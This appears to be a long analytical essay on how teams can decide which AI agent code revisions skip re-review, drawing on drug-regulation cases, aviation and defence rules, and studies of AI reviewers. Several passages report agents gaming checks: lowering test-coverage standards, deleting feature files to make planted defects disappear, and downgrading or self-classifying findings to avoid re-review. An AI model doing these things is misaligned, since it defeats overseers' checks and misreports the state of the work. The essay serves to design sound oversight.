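A customer's complaint revealed the problem in June 2018, more than six years later. The customer had tested the valsartan for leftover solvent and found an unknown peak on the chromatogram, a graph on which each substance in a sample appears as a peak. The peak came from NDMA. Zhejiang Huahai had seen a peak in the same area in its own tests but had dismissed it as noise. Chromatograms from the company's 2012 process validation also had at least one unidentified peak there.

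Zhejiang Huahai replied that predicting NDMA would have required going beyond normal industry practice and that its development study had been adequate. The FDA disagreed. The agency's own tests also found NDMA in valsartan from a second process that did not use the solvent, so the company's investigation had missed part of the problem. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that European inspectors also faulted the original change, finding that the company had not recognised the need to control the new risks its process introduced.

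The FDA criticised the company's assessment of the change but did not accuse it of reporting the change in the wrong class. The case still matters for classification because anyone deciding whether the solvent "may affect the impurity profile" would have relied on that assessment. A higher class gives a regulator the chance to ask about impurities the company has overlooked. But the regulator would have started from the company's data, and the company wasn't looking for NDMA. The agent's tests in the payment example had the same weakness.

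The FDA put the company on an import alert in September 2018. It also demanded better procedures for managing changes and a review of whether the company had properly evaluated its other ingredients for impurities. It closed the warning letter in November 2021.

### Changes that nobody reported

The FDA can overrule a company's classification of a change only if it knows about the change. KVK Tech, a generic drug manufacturer in Pennsylvania, bought the active ingredient for its hydroxyzine tablets from a foreign factory without notifying the FDA or asking for authorisation. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Generic Pharmaceuticals Manufacturer Pleads Guilty, Agrees to $1.5 Million Criminal Penalty*, the company shipped at least 62 batches of these tablets between January 2011 and October 2013. An affiliated company later pleaded guilty to distributing adulterated drugs. The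 admission concerned an unreported source, so it doesn't show whether anyone at KVK Tech had considered the change and called it minor.

In an older case, Mutual Pharmaceutical, another Pennsylvania firm, deliberately concealed manufacturing changes from the FDA. Some of its tablets were too soft, split or stuck to the machines. Employees ground up and remixed the failed batches, sometimes with extra lubricant, which can alter how much of a drug the body absorbs. The company did not seek the FDA's approval for these changes. It switched batch numbers to hide the extra processing and made false statements in its annual reports, where the FDA would have looked for minor changes.

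In July 1989 a senior executive told an FDA inspector that the company had never reprocessed a batch. In May 1992 a former production manager told federal prosecutors that it had. Other employees confirmed his or her account, and some supplied handwritten notes and copies of internal records. The company pleaded guilty and paid a fine of $3.25 million. In 1995 a jury convicted the senior vice president of operations and the director of quality control, who had directed employees to rework the batches.

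## Writing a definition of minor that others can apply

A team that runs a review loop should write its own definition of a minor revision before any agent starts work. Once a revision exists, somebody wants to merge it and can use any vague wording in the definition to justify doing so. A definition written beforehand also lets a second person or a program classify the same revision and compare the answer with the author agent's.

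### Three forms of rule

Civil aviation judges whether a change is minor mainly by its effect, European medicines rules list minor changes with conditions, and American defence rules list the effects that make a change major. Each approach fails in a different way.

| Form of rule | What it catches | What it misses | How an author can stretch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of effect, such as "no appreciable effect on behaviour" | New kinds of change, if the author notices the effect | Effects the author hasn't thought of | Argue that the effect is too small to count |
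| Closed list of minor changes, with conditions | Everything that isn't on the list | Harmful changes that fit a listed description | Describe the change in the list's words |
| List of effects that make a change major | Listed effects, however short the edit | Effects that nobody listed | Deny the effect, or make the change somewhere the list doesn't mention |

Software developers already apply a test of effect to their own work. Under semantic versioning, a numbering convention, the developers of a software library call a release "major" if it could break programs that use the library, and "minor" or "patch" if it couldn't. According to *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026), a review of earlier studies, 35.7% of minor releases and 23.8% of patch releases in Maven, a distribution system for Java libraries, contain at least one breaking change. Developers probably mislabel many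 of these releases by oversight, since they can't reliably identify every breaking change. The agent in the payment example would likewise have judged its own revision minor under any test of effect.

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that lets some code changes skip human review. For a change to qualify, a language model must place every part of it in one of a closed list of safe categories, such as formatting, comments, dead code removal or added tests, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. A single risk signal, such as a possible logic error or a security weakness, sends the change to a person. Ordinary software also excludes certain files and any code subject to financial reporting controls.

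Engineers reversed RADAR-reviewed changes at a third of the rate for other changes, and production incidents were a fiftieth as common. RADAR selects changes that look safe, so the low rates suggest that the selection works but don't show what human reviewers would have found in the same changes.

An author could stretch even a closed list, as two of Meta's safe categories show. "Refactoring without behavioral change" depends on the change's effect, and "defensive programming additions" arguably describes the payment revision, which added a safeguard against double charges. A list therefore needs conditions that somebody can check without trusting the author's description. RADAR's route for changes written by people also excludes any change that a reviewer has already rejected, so a revision of such a change always goes back to a person.

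A list of effects works best when it names specific places in the code, because an agent may not be able to tell which places matter. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, planted defects in 25 pull requests (proposed code changes) and asked three models to find and fix them. Some defects broke a project's architecture rules, for example by making the data layer depend on a web page. Working alone, the models repaired these in 5 to 19 of 45 runs. When a checker reported where the violation was and what the repair should achieve, they did so in 35 to 45. This suggests that a team should write down which parts of its code are sensitive, although the experiment tested repairs rather than classification, and Wynter's company sells the checker.

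### A model rule for software revisions

The three forms have different gaps, so a rule can combine them. The following one would suit the online shop in the payment example.

1. Compare the revised work with the last version that the reviewer examined. Treat all edits since then as one change.
2. The change is major if any edit does one of the following:
   - touches a named file or folder, here the ones for payments, login, customer data, database structure, release settings, instructions to agents, and this rule
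   - alters an interface, meaning anything that other code or an outside service relies on, such as a function's inputs or the contents of a message
   - adds, alters or removes a test
   - alters a permission, meaning what a person or program may read, change, run or spend
   - deletes a file or empties it of working code
3. The change is minor only if nothing in step 2 applies and every edit is one of these:
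   - a spelling correction in a comment or document that no program or agent reads as an instruction
   - a change of layout that the team's formatting program makes by itself
   - a spelling correction in a message to users, if the old text appears nowhere else in the code
4. Every other change is major, and so is a change whose class is in doubt.

The entry on tests is stricter than Meta's list, which treats added tests as safe. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) gives a reason for this. The study injected faults into 145 pull requests and had language models write tests for the faulty code. For 8.4% to 16.9% of the faults, the new tests required the faulty behavior, so a later correct fix would fail them.

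Deletion is on the list because it can make a finding disappear. In Wynter's experiment, the largest model, Claude Fable 5.1, worked alone in 125 runs and removed the planted defect in 44 of them by deleting part of the new feature, usually a whole file. A loop that only checked whether the defect was gone would have counted those runs as successes.

The rule also restricts changes to itself. Tsuji's *Human-on-the-Loop* describes a loop at the company airCloset in which agents write, review and fix code. Agents sometimes relaxed the standard instead of fixing a violation, for example by lowering the share of code that tests had to cover. The company now requires human approval for any such change.

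"Doubt" needs a meaning that other people can observe. The agent in the payment example was wrong but had no doubts, so an instruction to send doubtful cases to re-review would not have caught the error. Under the model rule, a change is in doubt if no entry in step 3 plainly fits, if two classifiers disagree, or if the classification is missing. Similarly, Tsuji's loop counts a review that ends without a verdict as a request for changes. Unlike European medicines law, the model rule has no middle class for unlisted changes.

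### The payment revision under the rule

The three-line payment revision is major because it touches payment code and changes the message the shop sends to its payment provider. Anyone can tell from the file's name that it touches payment code, without knowing what an idempotency key is.

Suppose instead that the retry code was in a general networking file that nobody had listed, and that the classifier overlooked the change to the message. The revision would still be major, because a new line of working code isn't a spelling correction or a change of layout. The author would have to misdescribe the edit to have it treated as minor, and anyone who opened the diff would see that the description was false.

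The rule also treats some revisions as major unnecessarily, such as a spelling correction to a comment in the payments folder. The team could add an exception, but each exception is another description that the author could interpret too broadly.

### One round counts as one change

Step 1 stops an author from presenting a large revision as several small ones. If the reviewer records six findings and the agent fixes each in a separate commit (a saved set of edits), the classifier looks at all six fixes together. European medicines regulators treat grouped variations similarly.

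The baseline changes only when a reviewer examines the work. If a minor revision skips re-review and the agent then edits the work again, the classifier compares the result with the version before both edits. The author also can't avoid a required revision by promising to make it later. Tsuji's company had to forbid its AI reviewer from downgrading a finding on the grounds that the author would deal with it "in a separate PR" or "incrementally".

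Judging the edits together also makes sense because agents often break their own earlier work. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) followed ten models through chains of requests on the same code. In 1,251 places, an agent's edit broke a test that had to keep passing, and in 1,111 of them the test belonged to an earlier request in the same chain, so the agent had broken something it built in a previous conversation. These were new requests rather than fixes after review, but a fix for the sixth finding could undo the fix for the second in the same way. In *SWE-CI* (2026), which tested repeated rounds of maintenance, most models broke at least one passing test in more than three quarters of runs.

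### Why a reviewer's labels are not a severity scale

Many reviewing tools label their comments, so a team might exempt any revision that answers a "nitpick". Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, studied the labels of CodeRabbit, a commercial reviewing agent. Its main labels are "potential issue" for a suspected bug, "refactor suggestion" for working code that could be better structured, and "nitpick" for a small style issue.

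These labels describe kinds of comment, so a suspected bug may be trivial, and a refactoring may require the author to rewrite half a file. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb kept the word "severity" in their data's column names but did not treat the labels as an ordered scale, because nobody had independently checked what the labels measure.

The mix of labels also varied with the agent that wrote the code. In a set of 35,248 comments on the work of five agents, "nitpick" made up 20.5% of comments on OpenAI Codex's code and 7.8% on Claude Code's. "Refactor suggestion" made up 35.0% on Claude Code's and 10.5% on Copilot's. The agents' projects, languages and change sizes also differed, so the figures don't show that one agent writes better code. But a rule that exempted nitpicks would let one agent skip re-review far more often than another, for reasons the team couldn't identify. It would also classify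 a revision by the comment that prompted it rather than by the edit.

### How well people and models agree

A rule is only useful if different people apply it in the same way, and experts often disagree about review comments. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) asked three experienced developers to sort 60 comments into those that identified a known bug, other valid suggestions, and noise. Pairs of developers agreed on 48% to 75% of the comments. A language model matched the majority on 71.7%. In most of its remaining errors, the model labeled a real bug report as a mere suggestion, which is a downgrade, even though it had nothing to gain.

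Percentages like these can mislead, because two people who guess will agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) gives the usual formula:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of cases on which the two raters agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

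Suppose two people classify 100 revisions, and each calls 90 minor and 10 major. By chance they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. If they agree on 84%, kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. They both call 82 revisions minor, but they agree on only 2 of the 10 that each calls major. Whether the other 16 revisions skip re-review would depend on who classified them.

Models agree fairly well with people when sorting comments by subject, such as bug, test or documentation. Ben Sghaier, Weyssow and Sahraoui (2026), in *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness*, report a kappa of 0.88 on 100 comments, and *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) reports 0.86 on 200. *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (2026) reports 0.73 with 12 categories.

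Severity seems harder to agree on. In *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the author and a panel of four models graded the same 18 defects and reached a kappa of only 0.46, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.81 because the sample was so small. People can also disagree about whether a finding is genuine. Five expert reviewers in *Fidelity Probes for Specification--Code Alignment* (2026) agreed 61% of the time, but their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.13.

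This is why the model rule depends on whether an edit touches a test or a named file, and avoids words such as "appreciable" and "significant". Tsuji similarly reports that when airCloset's guidelines were plain checklists, the AI reviewer could grade the same violation Major in one pull request and Nit in another. Its grades became much more consistent after the company gave each item a severity and a scope.

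### Testing the rule before use

A team can find out whether its rule is clear enough in a day or two:

1. Collect about 60 past revisions, roughly half of which look major. Include short edits with serious effects and long edits with none.
2. Give the rule and the diffs to two people and to any model that will apply the rule. Each classifies every revision alone, and the model starts a new conversation for each one.
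3. Calculate kappa for the two people, and for the model with each of them. Set the pass mark beforehand.
4. Let the people settle their disagreements. Then count the revisions that they settled as major but that a person or the model had called minor.
5. Rewrite the entries that caused trouble and repeat the test on different revisions.

A reasonable pass mark for kappa is 0.61, the minimum that *VeeReview* (2026) set in advance for its own raters. They reached 0.154, so their labels were too inconsistent to serve as a reference. The count in step 4 matters more than kappa, because kappa treats both kinds of error alike. Calling a major revision minor lets it skip re-review, which is worse than the time lost when a minor revision is called major.

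The sample should contain many major revisions because kappa is unreliable when one class is rare. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, some model judges had kappas near or below zero on rare violations even though they agreed with people in most cases. If 60 revisions are evenly divided between major and minor, two raters who agree on 54 get a kappa of 0.8, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.65 to 0.95.

The test also needs people, because three models that approve of a rule may share the same misreading of it. In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), models agreed with one another at kappas of 0.67 to 0.80 but with human coders at only 0.46 to 0.52.

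### When skipping re-review pays

Let *p* be the chance that a revision contains a defect that re-review would catch, *C* the cost of re-review, and *D* the average cost of such a defect once the work is in use. Skipping re-review saves *C* and loses *p* × *D* on average, so it pays only if

*p* < *C* / *D*.

With invented costs of $3 for a re-review and $600 for a defect, the break-even chance is 0.5%, or one revision in 200.

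Reviewers miss defects, which strengthens the case for skipping re-review. The best AI reviewers that Pereira and colleagues tested found about a third of the known defects. If re-review catches only a third, skipping it is the better choice as long as fewer than 1.5% of revisions contain a defect. A re-reviewer with a short diff and a list of findings may catch more, since the tested reviewers read whole pull requests and could not run the code.

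Actual defect rates are often higher. According to *RippleGUItester* (2026), 12.2% of 97,347 changes merged into the Firefox browser introduced new bugs, despite review and testing. If a further review caught a third of those, *p* would be about 4%, and skipping that review would save money only if the average bug cost less than about $74. But many of those changes were much larger than a typical revision. The agents in *TensorBench* (2026) broke at least one existing test with 16.1% to 36.7% of their patches. Automated tests catch such failures without a reviewer, so a loop should run them before anyone classifies the revision.

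For a corrected spelling in a comment, *p* might be one in 10,000, so re-review would save six cents on average and cost $3. For a payment error that affects many customers, *D* might be $60,000, which lowers the break-even chance to 0.005%. No team can estimate a chance that small for a particular edit, so it makes more sense to list the files where a defect would be expensive and re-review every change to them.

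### The case against a wide major class

The model rule makes most revisions major, at a cost of more than $3 each. Harmless revisions also delay the review of dangerous ones when the queue is long. At Meta, changes per developer rose by 51% in a year, mostly because of AI agents, and Adams and colleagues saw thousands of changes waiting for review in some large groups. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) argues that human review of every line would limit agents to the speed at which people read, and that the amount of review should depend on risk.

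Delay is a weaker objection when the reviewer is an agent. In Tsuji's loop, even a Minor finding blocks a merge. Pull requests went through an average of 10.8 rounds of review and fixing, yet the median time to merge was 31 minutes.

But extra reviews can also do harm. When Wynter asked agents working alone to review changes that had no defects, the agents usually edited the code anyway. *C* should therefore include the expected damage from such edits.

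Someone who re-reviews 50 harmless revisions in a row will probably give the next one less attention, and may stop reading. Some indirect evidence comes from how authors respond to reviewers' comments. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found that developers had replied to only 31,073 of 332,693 CodeRabbit comments, and had rejected 56.3% of those they answered. Some of the developers who didn't reply may still have read the comment and made the change.

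A team can start with a short list of minor changes and lengthen it as evidence accumulates. Meta widened its exemption this way, raising one risk threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues report no rise in harm, but they give reversal and incident rates only for the whole period, so the effect of raising the threshold is uncertain. Under the model rule, revisions that only add tests are a good first candidate, because they are common and Meta already treats them as safe. If re-reviews of several hundred such revisions found almost no problems, the team could move them to the minor list, with conditions.

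## Choosing who classifies and how disputes are settled

A team that has defined a minor revision still has to decide who applies the definition. In defence, civil aviation and pharmaceuticals, the developer of a product may propose how a change is classified, and an outside authority can correct that classification.

| | US defence | European civil aviation | Medicines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes the class | The contractor | Engineers at an approved design organisation | The company |
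| Who decides it | The contractor at first, and the government if the two disagree | An authorised signatory at the same organisation | The company, when it chooses which kind of notice to send |
| Default class | Minor, if the change has none of the listed effects | Major, unless the change has no appreciable effect | Type IB, the middle class, in Europe; none in the US |
| Who can overrule | The government | EASA | The FDA, EMA or a national authority |
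| What the authority checks later | The contractor's process for handling changes | Samples of past classifications | Annual reports in the US, Type IA notifications in Europe |

The developer proposes the class because it knows the change best. But the class also affects the developer, because it determines who will examine the change next. UK CAA's *GM 21.A.91 Classification of changes to a type certificate (TC)*, guidance from Britain's aviation regulator, gives the purpose of classification as determining "the approval route to be followed".

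The industries differ most in their defaults. In defence, a change is major only if somebody can identify a listed effect, and *Data Delivery Description* (2012), an Army document, puts every other proposal in Class II. UK CAA's *21.A.91 Classification of changes to a type-certificate*, which has the same test as the European rule, makes a change major unless it has no appreciable effect. An engineer who has overlooked an effect will choose "minor" under either rule. The default matters more when an engineer is unsure, because choosing "minor" in aviation requires ruling out any appreciable effect, while in defence it only requires finding no listed effect.

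Outside authorities also review classifications at different times. DCMA engineers evaluate individual proposals (DCMA, 2025), while EASA mostly samples a company's minor changes after the company has approved them. According to guidance reprinted by SASSofia (2022), a training firm, a change approved as minor before EASA decided on an airworthiness directive normally keeps that classification, but EASA may review and reclassify it.

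All three industries let the developer make the first decision partly because officials are scarce. This reason is much weaker in an agent loop, where a second model can classify a revision for a few cents. The deterrents are weaker too, since an author agent has no money or approval to lose. A team that also lets the author propose a class therefore needs the outside check even more than these industries do.

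### Six ways to assign the decision

| Who decides | Cost per revision | Independence from the author | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author agent | Almost nothing | None | It repeats in the class the mistake it made in the fix |
| The reviewer, when issuing the finding | Almost nothing | High | The edit turns out riskier than the request |
| A separate model | A few cents | Depends on what it reads | It trusts the author's description or shares its misreading |
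| A fixed program | Almost nothing, plus the upkeep of its lists | High | It misses a danger that nobody listed |
| A person | Minutes of work and often hours of waiting | High, unless the person wants the merge | Approval out of habit |
| Nobody, because every revision gets a re-review | A full re-review | No class to dispute | Long queues and needless further edits |

Letting the author agent decide is common in practice. Microsoft's DevSquad Copilot is a set of agents that takes a software feature from the first idea to the finished code. It sorts each change by impact before an agent acts on it. A high-impact change, such as a new service, needs a full review, and *DevSquad Copilot* states that "no medium or high impact change executes without explicit approval". A low-impact change, such as a typo fix, a log message or a formatting change, goes ahead without the developer's approval.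 It also skips the comparison with the specification and the review that normally comes before a pull request.

In Microsoft's *Build a Feature*, a walkthrough of the system, the agent that will write the code also classifies the task. This arrangement has some safeguards. The agent classifies the task before it has a finished edit to defend, and if a low-impact task proves more complex, the agent must pause and reclassify it as medium. A team can also review the pull request afterwards. But the agent has to notice the complexity itself, and it classifies the task based on the work it expects to do. Microsoft's *Architecture Decisions* includes the fast track for low-impact tasks in a design meant to balance speed against the developer's understanding of the code, so the designers chose it deliberately.

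Some human projects trust their authors just as much. nf-core, a project that develops scientific data pipelines, has rules called *Review process scope* that let an author dismiss a reviewer's request for changes if the author considers it out of date and resolved. An author who has an approval may also merge after dealing with any open questions "to a common-sense level of satisfaction". This probably works better among people than among AI agents, because people will want the same reviewers' goodwill later.

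*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes a system in which the research agent decides which criticisms of its own work to accept. In each of five runs, the agent proposed questions, and a second model, the critic, commented on the best five. The agent fully or partly adopted 89 of the critic's 119 points. It had to record its reasons for rejecting the others, which were mostly references it hadn't checked in full or suggestions about candidates it had already dropped. In every run, the criticism changed how the agent compared or measured things, but it never changed which question the agent chose.

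Later in each run, a reviewer from another model family recomputed the results and graded its findings. The research agent adopted 29 of the 40 findings and partly adopted the other 11. No reviewer then checked the final papers against those findings, so only the agent's own account shows what it left out. The only critical finding was that a draft had presented a result without applying a test the agent had set for itself beforehand, and the agent withdrew the claim. Fujimura's agent had no re-review to avoid, so its willingness to accept findings is weak evidence of how an agent behaves when accepting one means more delay.

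The reviewer can classify the revision as minor or major when it issues the finding. This takes almost no extra work, but the reviewer hasn't seen the edit yet. In Imbue's trials, the weaker fixer changed 46 lines on average when it received full review comments, and 343 in one case. A reviewer can limit this problem by stating which files the fix should touch and which tests it should pass, and by classifying the revision as major if it goes any further.

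The reviewer can also say what kind of fault it has found. *VALG* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for machine-learning theory that sorts failed proofs by whether the fault lies in a single derivation, the structure of the proof or the theorem itself. Only a fault in the theorem leads to a new version of the problem, which the system labels as different from the original. In software, a mistyped variable, a flawed design and a wrong requirement also need different treatment. The payment finding concerned the design of the retry, so the reviewer could have called any fix major before seeing one.

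A fixed program gives the same answer every time, and argument can't change it, but it checks only the criteria on its list. *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%* (Stark, 2026) describes the policy at Ona, a company that sells coding agents. A change is low-risk if it has fewer than 1,000 changed lines and doesn't touch any of five sensitive areas, such as database migrations, login and permissions, or audit logging. Payments aren't one of the five, so the three-line payment fix would have met all six criteria, and only the reviewing agent's general judgement could have sent it to a person.

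Ona uses an AI agent to apply the criteria because some of them require understanding the code. Its engineers may not classify their own changes, since Stark thinks self-classification tempts people to game the system. The agent can approve a review, but a person must always click the merge button. Stark says approvals now arrive while engineers still have the change in mind, so they merge at once. This means the person who merges is usually the one who wanted the change, which makes the human step a weaker check. Stark reports faster approvals and three times as many deployments, but no figures for defects.

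Independent reviewers may still not examine a change closely. At Vercel, a web hosting company, reviewers approved more than half of all pull requests without a comment and 18% in under five minutes, according to *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026).

### What a second model should see

A separate model that classifies revisions needs to do so in a new conversation, because an agent that classifies in the conversation that produced the work tends to rate its own work too favorably. Ona's agent reviews each change in an isolated environment for similar reasons. One of Microsoft's proposed designs gives validating agents their own contexts to reduce bias.

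The new conversation should contain the requirement, the finding, the version the reviewer last examined and the diff, but not the author's argument that the revision is minor. A model that first reads a message headed "small safety fix, no behaviour change" is in much the same position as the FAA when it relied on Boeing's description of MCAS. Phamous and colleagues give their classifier the title and description of each change as well as the diff, but they reduce the risk that it relies on the description by making it quote lines from the diff before it states a class.

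The classifier may need facts that only the author has, such as why a file moved. It can ask for them after recording a provisional class, and the record should show whether the answer changed the class.

Using a classifier from a different model family may help, because models trained in the same way could make the same misreading. But the evidence is thin, and changing families also changes how strict the judge is. In Fujimura's study, Gemini 4 Argon gave five final papers an average score of 5.4 out of 10, while Muse Wonder gave the same papers 4.1. One paper received "minor revision" twice from Gemini, but "reject" and "major revision" from Muse. Both models found the same weaknesses, chiefly in generality and clarity. A team that changes its classifier could therefore see many more or fewer minor revisions without any change in the work. Ona treats a new model as a material change to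 its policy, which needs a senior manager's approval.

### Vercel's 671 unreviewed changes

Vercel, which has published the most detailed figures for a separate classifier, uses a Gemini model to label each pull request HIGH or LOW risk. Changes to payments, login, data integrity, security and infrastructure are HIGH and always need a human reviewer. Changes to styling, documentation and tests are LOW, as is refactoring, and an agent approves them. Two fixed rules override the model. A change to 100 or more files is always HIGH, and changes to certain protected files always need human review.

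Each assessment costs about 5.4 cents. Vercel's reported $51 a week would therefore cover roughly 940 assessments for about 400 pull requests, presumably because the model reassesses a pull request when it changes. The average time to merge fell from 29 hours to 10.9.

Vercel reverted none of the 671 LOW changes that skipped human review, and two of the 513 that people reviewed anyway. Phamous and colleagues conclude that skipping review made no measurable difference.

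The figures support a narrower conclusion. Engineers chose the 513 LOW changes that were reviewed, and they may have picked the ones that worried them. With no reverts among the 671 unreviewed changes, the true revert rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, above the 0.39% for reviewed changes. If the two rates were equal, Vercel would have seen no reverts about 7% of the time by chance.

Counting reverts also misses much of the harm. Developers often fix a bad change with another change instead of reverting it, and they can't revert a defect they haven't noticed. A customer might first see a double charge on a bank statement weeks later, and the shop would then patch the retry code rather than revert the original merge. A security flaw can go unnoticed for years. Vercel also counted rollbacks, in which it returned the live site to an earlier version, and traced none to an automatically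 approved change, but rollbacks also happen only when someone notices a problem quickly.

Vercel is reporting on its own system, which runs on its own products, and it chose the measures, but it published some unflattering details. The classifier labels 92% of security changes and 93% of data integrity changes HIGH, so it mislabels about one in 13. The model defaults to LOW when it finds no evidence of risk in the diff. This is the American defence default, and it is hard to reconcile with Vercel's stated preference for false HIGHs over false LOWs. If the model gives no valid answer, a person reviews the change.

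The one rollback linked to an incident came from a change that the classifier had correctly labelled HIGH. A person reviewed and approved it. Correct classification only gets a revision to a reviewer, who can still miss the fault.

### Naming one agent responsible

When several agents work on a project, each may assume that classifying a revision is another agent's job. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested a general form of this problem. They gave software tasks to single agents and to teams of one manager and eight programmers. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Meeting both goals was impossible, so the agents had to choose between them.

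Teams of agents built programs that caught fewer cases than those built by single agents. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview and about 35 for two other recent models, but only 1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Session records suggest this was because agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, to notice that it would harm patients, or to try to fix it when they did. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the single agents' advantage.

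Several obvious remedies did not reliably close the gap. In some teams, programmers needed a reviewer's approval to finish each part, and revised it until the reviewer agreed. This did not reliably help, even when the instructions told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. Making every programmer personally responsible for safety was not a reliable fix either, and neither was requiring programmers to report concerns to the manager.

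Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the share of cases caught by an estimated 26 percentage points over the ordinary team. Adding a safety specification written by the manager raised the gain to 32 points. In a second task, a news recommender, the differences were smaller and the lead alone helped inconsistently, but the lead and specification together still worked best. All the agents were Claude models.

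For a review loop, the results suggest that letting any agent raise a revision's class is a poor substitute for having one named decision-maker, and that re-reviewing every revision won't catch a fault that each reviewer considers outside its part. The study does not show that the decision-maker must be independent, since the safety lead was one of the programmers. Independence matters because the author has an interest in how the revision is classified. The Department of Defense's change form addresses both the need for a named decision-maker and the author's interest by having separate signature blocks for the person who submits a proposal, the one who recommends an outcome and the one who decides.

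Most loops can use a fixed program to classify any revision to a listed file as major, and one named model, in a new conversation, to classify the rest. A person decides disputes and doubtful cases.

### When the reviewer is wrong

The main objection to taking the decision away from the author is that reviewers make mistakes too. An agent that must obey every finding will sometimes damage good work, and the same reviewer may then approve the damaged version on re-review.

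Review can make correct work worse, as happened to one of the 15 correct solutions in Imbue's test. In six of the eight solutions with findings, the reviewer asked only for more tests, and in the other two it pointed to real problems or possible edge cases. Most of these requests were reasonable, so the harm came less from false findings than from a fixer that went beyond the requests.

Imbue then changed the one sentence in the fixer's instructions that told it to fix the issues. The new versions told it to fix them when confident, or to skip anything it couldn't fix safely. Every version reduced the weaker model's excess edits and eliminated its worst regressions. The stronger model behaved much the same with or without the change. But in a review loop, the new wording would also let the author agent drop a required revision by reporting low confidence. The loop needs a way for the agent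 to leave a finding unfixed while keeping it open.

*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) studied how agents respond to mistaken complaints. In multi-turn coding sessions, a simulated user objected to working code without giving a failing case. Four Gemini models edited the code after 56% to 80% of these complaints.

Bui's remedy is a private record that the agent writes before it reads the reply. The record lists the agent's main claims about the work, its confidence in each claim and the check that supports it. If a vague complaint concerns a claim the agent is confident in, the agent keeps the code and asks which case failed, but it investigates specific complaints. With this record, needless edits fell to between 23% and 50%.

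Most needless edits wasted time without breaking anything. For the two models with published figures from these sessions, mistaken complaints led the agent to break a working requirement in 5% and 8% of cases, and in none with the record. The damage was greater when agents revised finished reports and calculations:

| Method | Good drafts spoiled after a mistaken complaint | Flawed drafts fixed after a valid one |
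|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 41 of 75 | 24 of 25 |
| Record written after reading the complaint | 34 of 75 | 24 of 25 |
| Record written before reading it | 9 of 75 | 23 of 25 |

An agent that has already read a complaint tends to write a record that agrees with it, so whether the agent writes the record before or after reading the complaint matters more than the record itself. Simply telling agents to stand firm works badly. In one test with unfinished code, agents told to do so left the code unchanged after 54% to 70% of valid bug reports.

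Bui tested only Gemini models, and the mistaken complaints were usually brief objections. A code reviewer normally names a line and gives a reason, which could make a mistaken finding more persuasive or easier to check. The results still show that obedience and stubbornness both have drawbacks, and that an agent handles criticism better when it compares the criticism with evidence it gathered earlier.

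### An appeal that holds up the work

Letting the author agent contest a finding can protect good work from bad findings, as long as someone else rules on the dispute. The following procedure would suit a small team.

1. Before submitting its work, the author records what it has checked, with the test or command that anyone can run again.
2. The reviewer supports each finding with a failing case or a requirement that the work breaks. If a finding has neither, the author may ask for one before editing.
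3. The author either makes the revision or contests the finding. It states whether it disputes the defect, the obligation to fix it or the class of the revision, and attaches evidence.
4. The work waits. The author may deal with other findings in the meantime, but nobody merges anything.
5. A person, or a model that neither wrote nor reviewed the work, examines the requirement, the code and the finding, and records a provisional view. Only then does it read the author's case and rerun the evidence.
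6. The ruling upholds the finding, withdraws it or changes the class. If the evidence doesn't settle the matter, the finding stands and a person decides.
7. The team keeps the ruling with its reasons, and adds it to the written rule if the same question is likely to come up again.

The fourth step removes most of the incentive to abuse the procedure. Because the author can't merge while an appeal is pending, a baseless appeal only delays the author. Otherwise, the author could skip re-review by contesting a finding.

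The author needs a ruling to lower the class of its own revision, but not to raise it. DevSquad has a similar rule for tasks that prove more complex.

A reviewer's failure to respond should never decide an appeal. At nf-core, a pull request can get stuck when a reviewer asks to re-review it and never does. After three months the author may merge it, but only if someone else has independently approved it. An agent loop can use a shorter limit, after which the appeal passes to another person.

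In the payment example, suppose the agent had contested the need for a re-review by arguing that its new key prevented double charges. It would have had to attach a check of that claim, such as a test with a simulated provider that takes the money but loses its reply. The test would have recorded two charges with two different keys, so an honest agent would have found its mistake while preparing the appeal.

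The same appeal procedure would help an agent that was right. If a reviewer objected that the retry code accepts negative amounts, but an earlier function already rejected them, the agent could submit a test showing this. Without an appeal, it would probably add a redundant check or rewrite code that worked.

### When an agent could earn the privilege

A team might still let an author agent classify revisions, much as a European design organisation earns a delegated privilege, but the agent's privilege should cover only one narrow kind of revision. The team could let the agent classify a revision without letting it merge the change, just as EASA separates classification from approval.

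The agent would first need a record of classifications that somebody had checked. EASA has smaller applicants sign each proposed classification before EASA approves it, and it accepts meeting notes or a simple register as documentation. Vercel's classifier similarly began by labelling changes without affecting them, and the team spent about three weeks adjusting its instructions. Engineers could then see and dispute the labels, and a LOW label removed the need for review only in the last phase.

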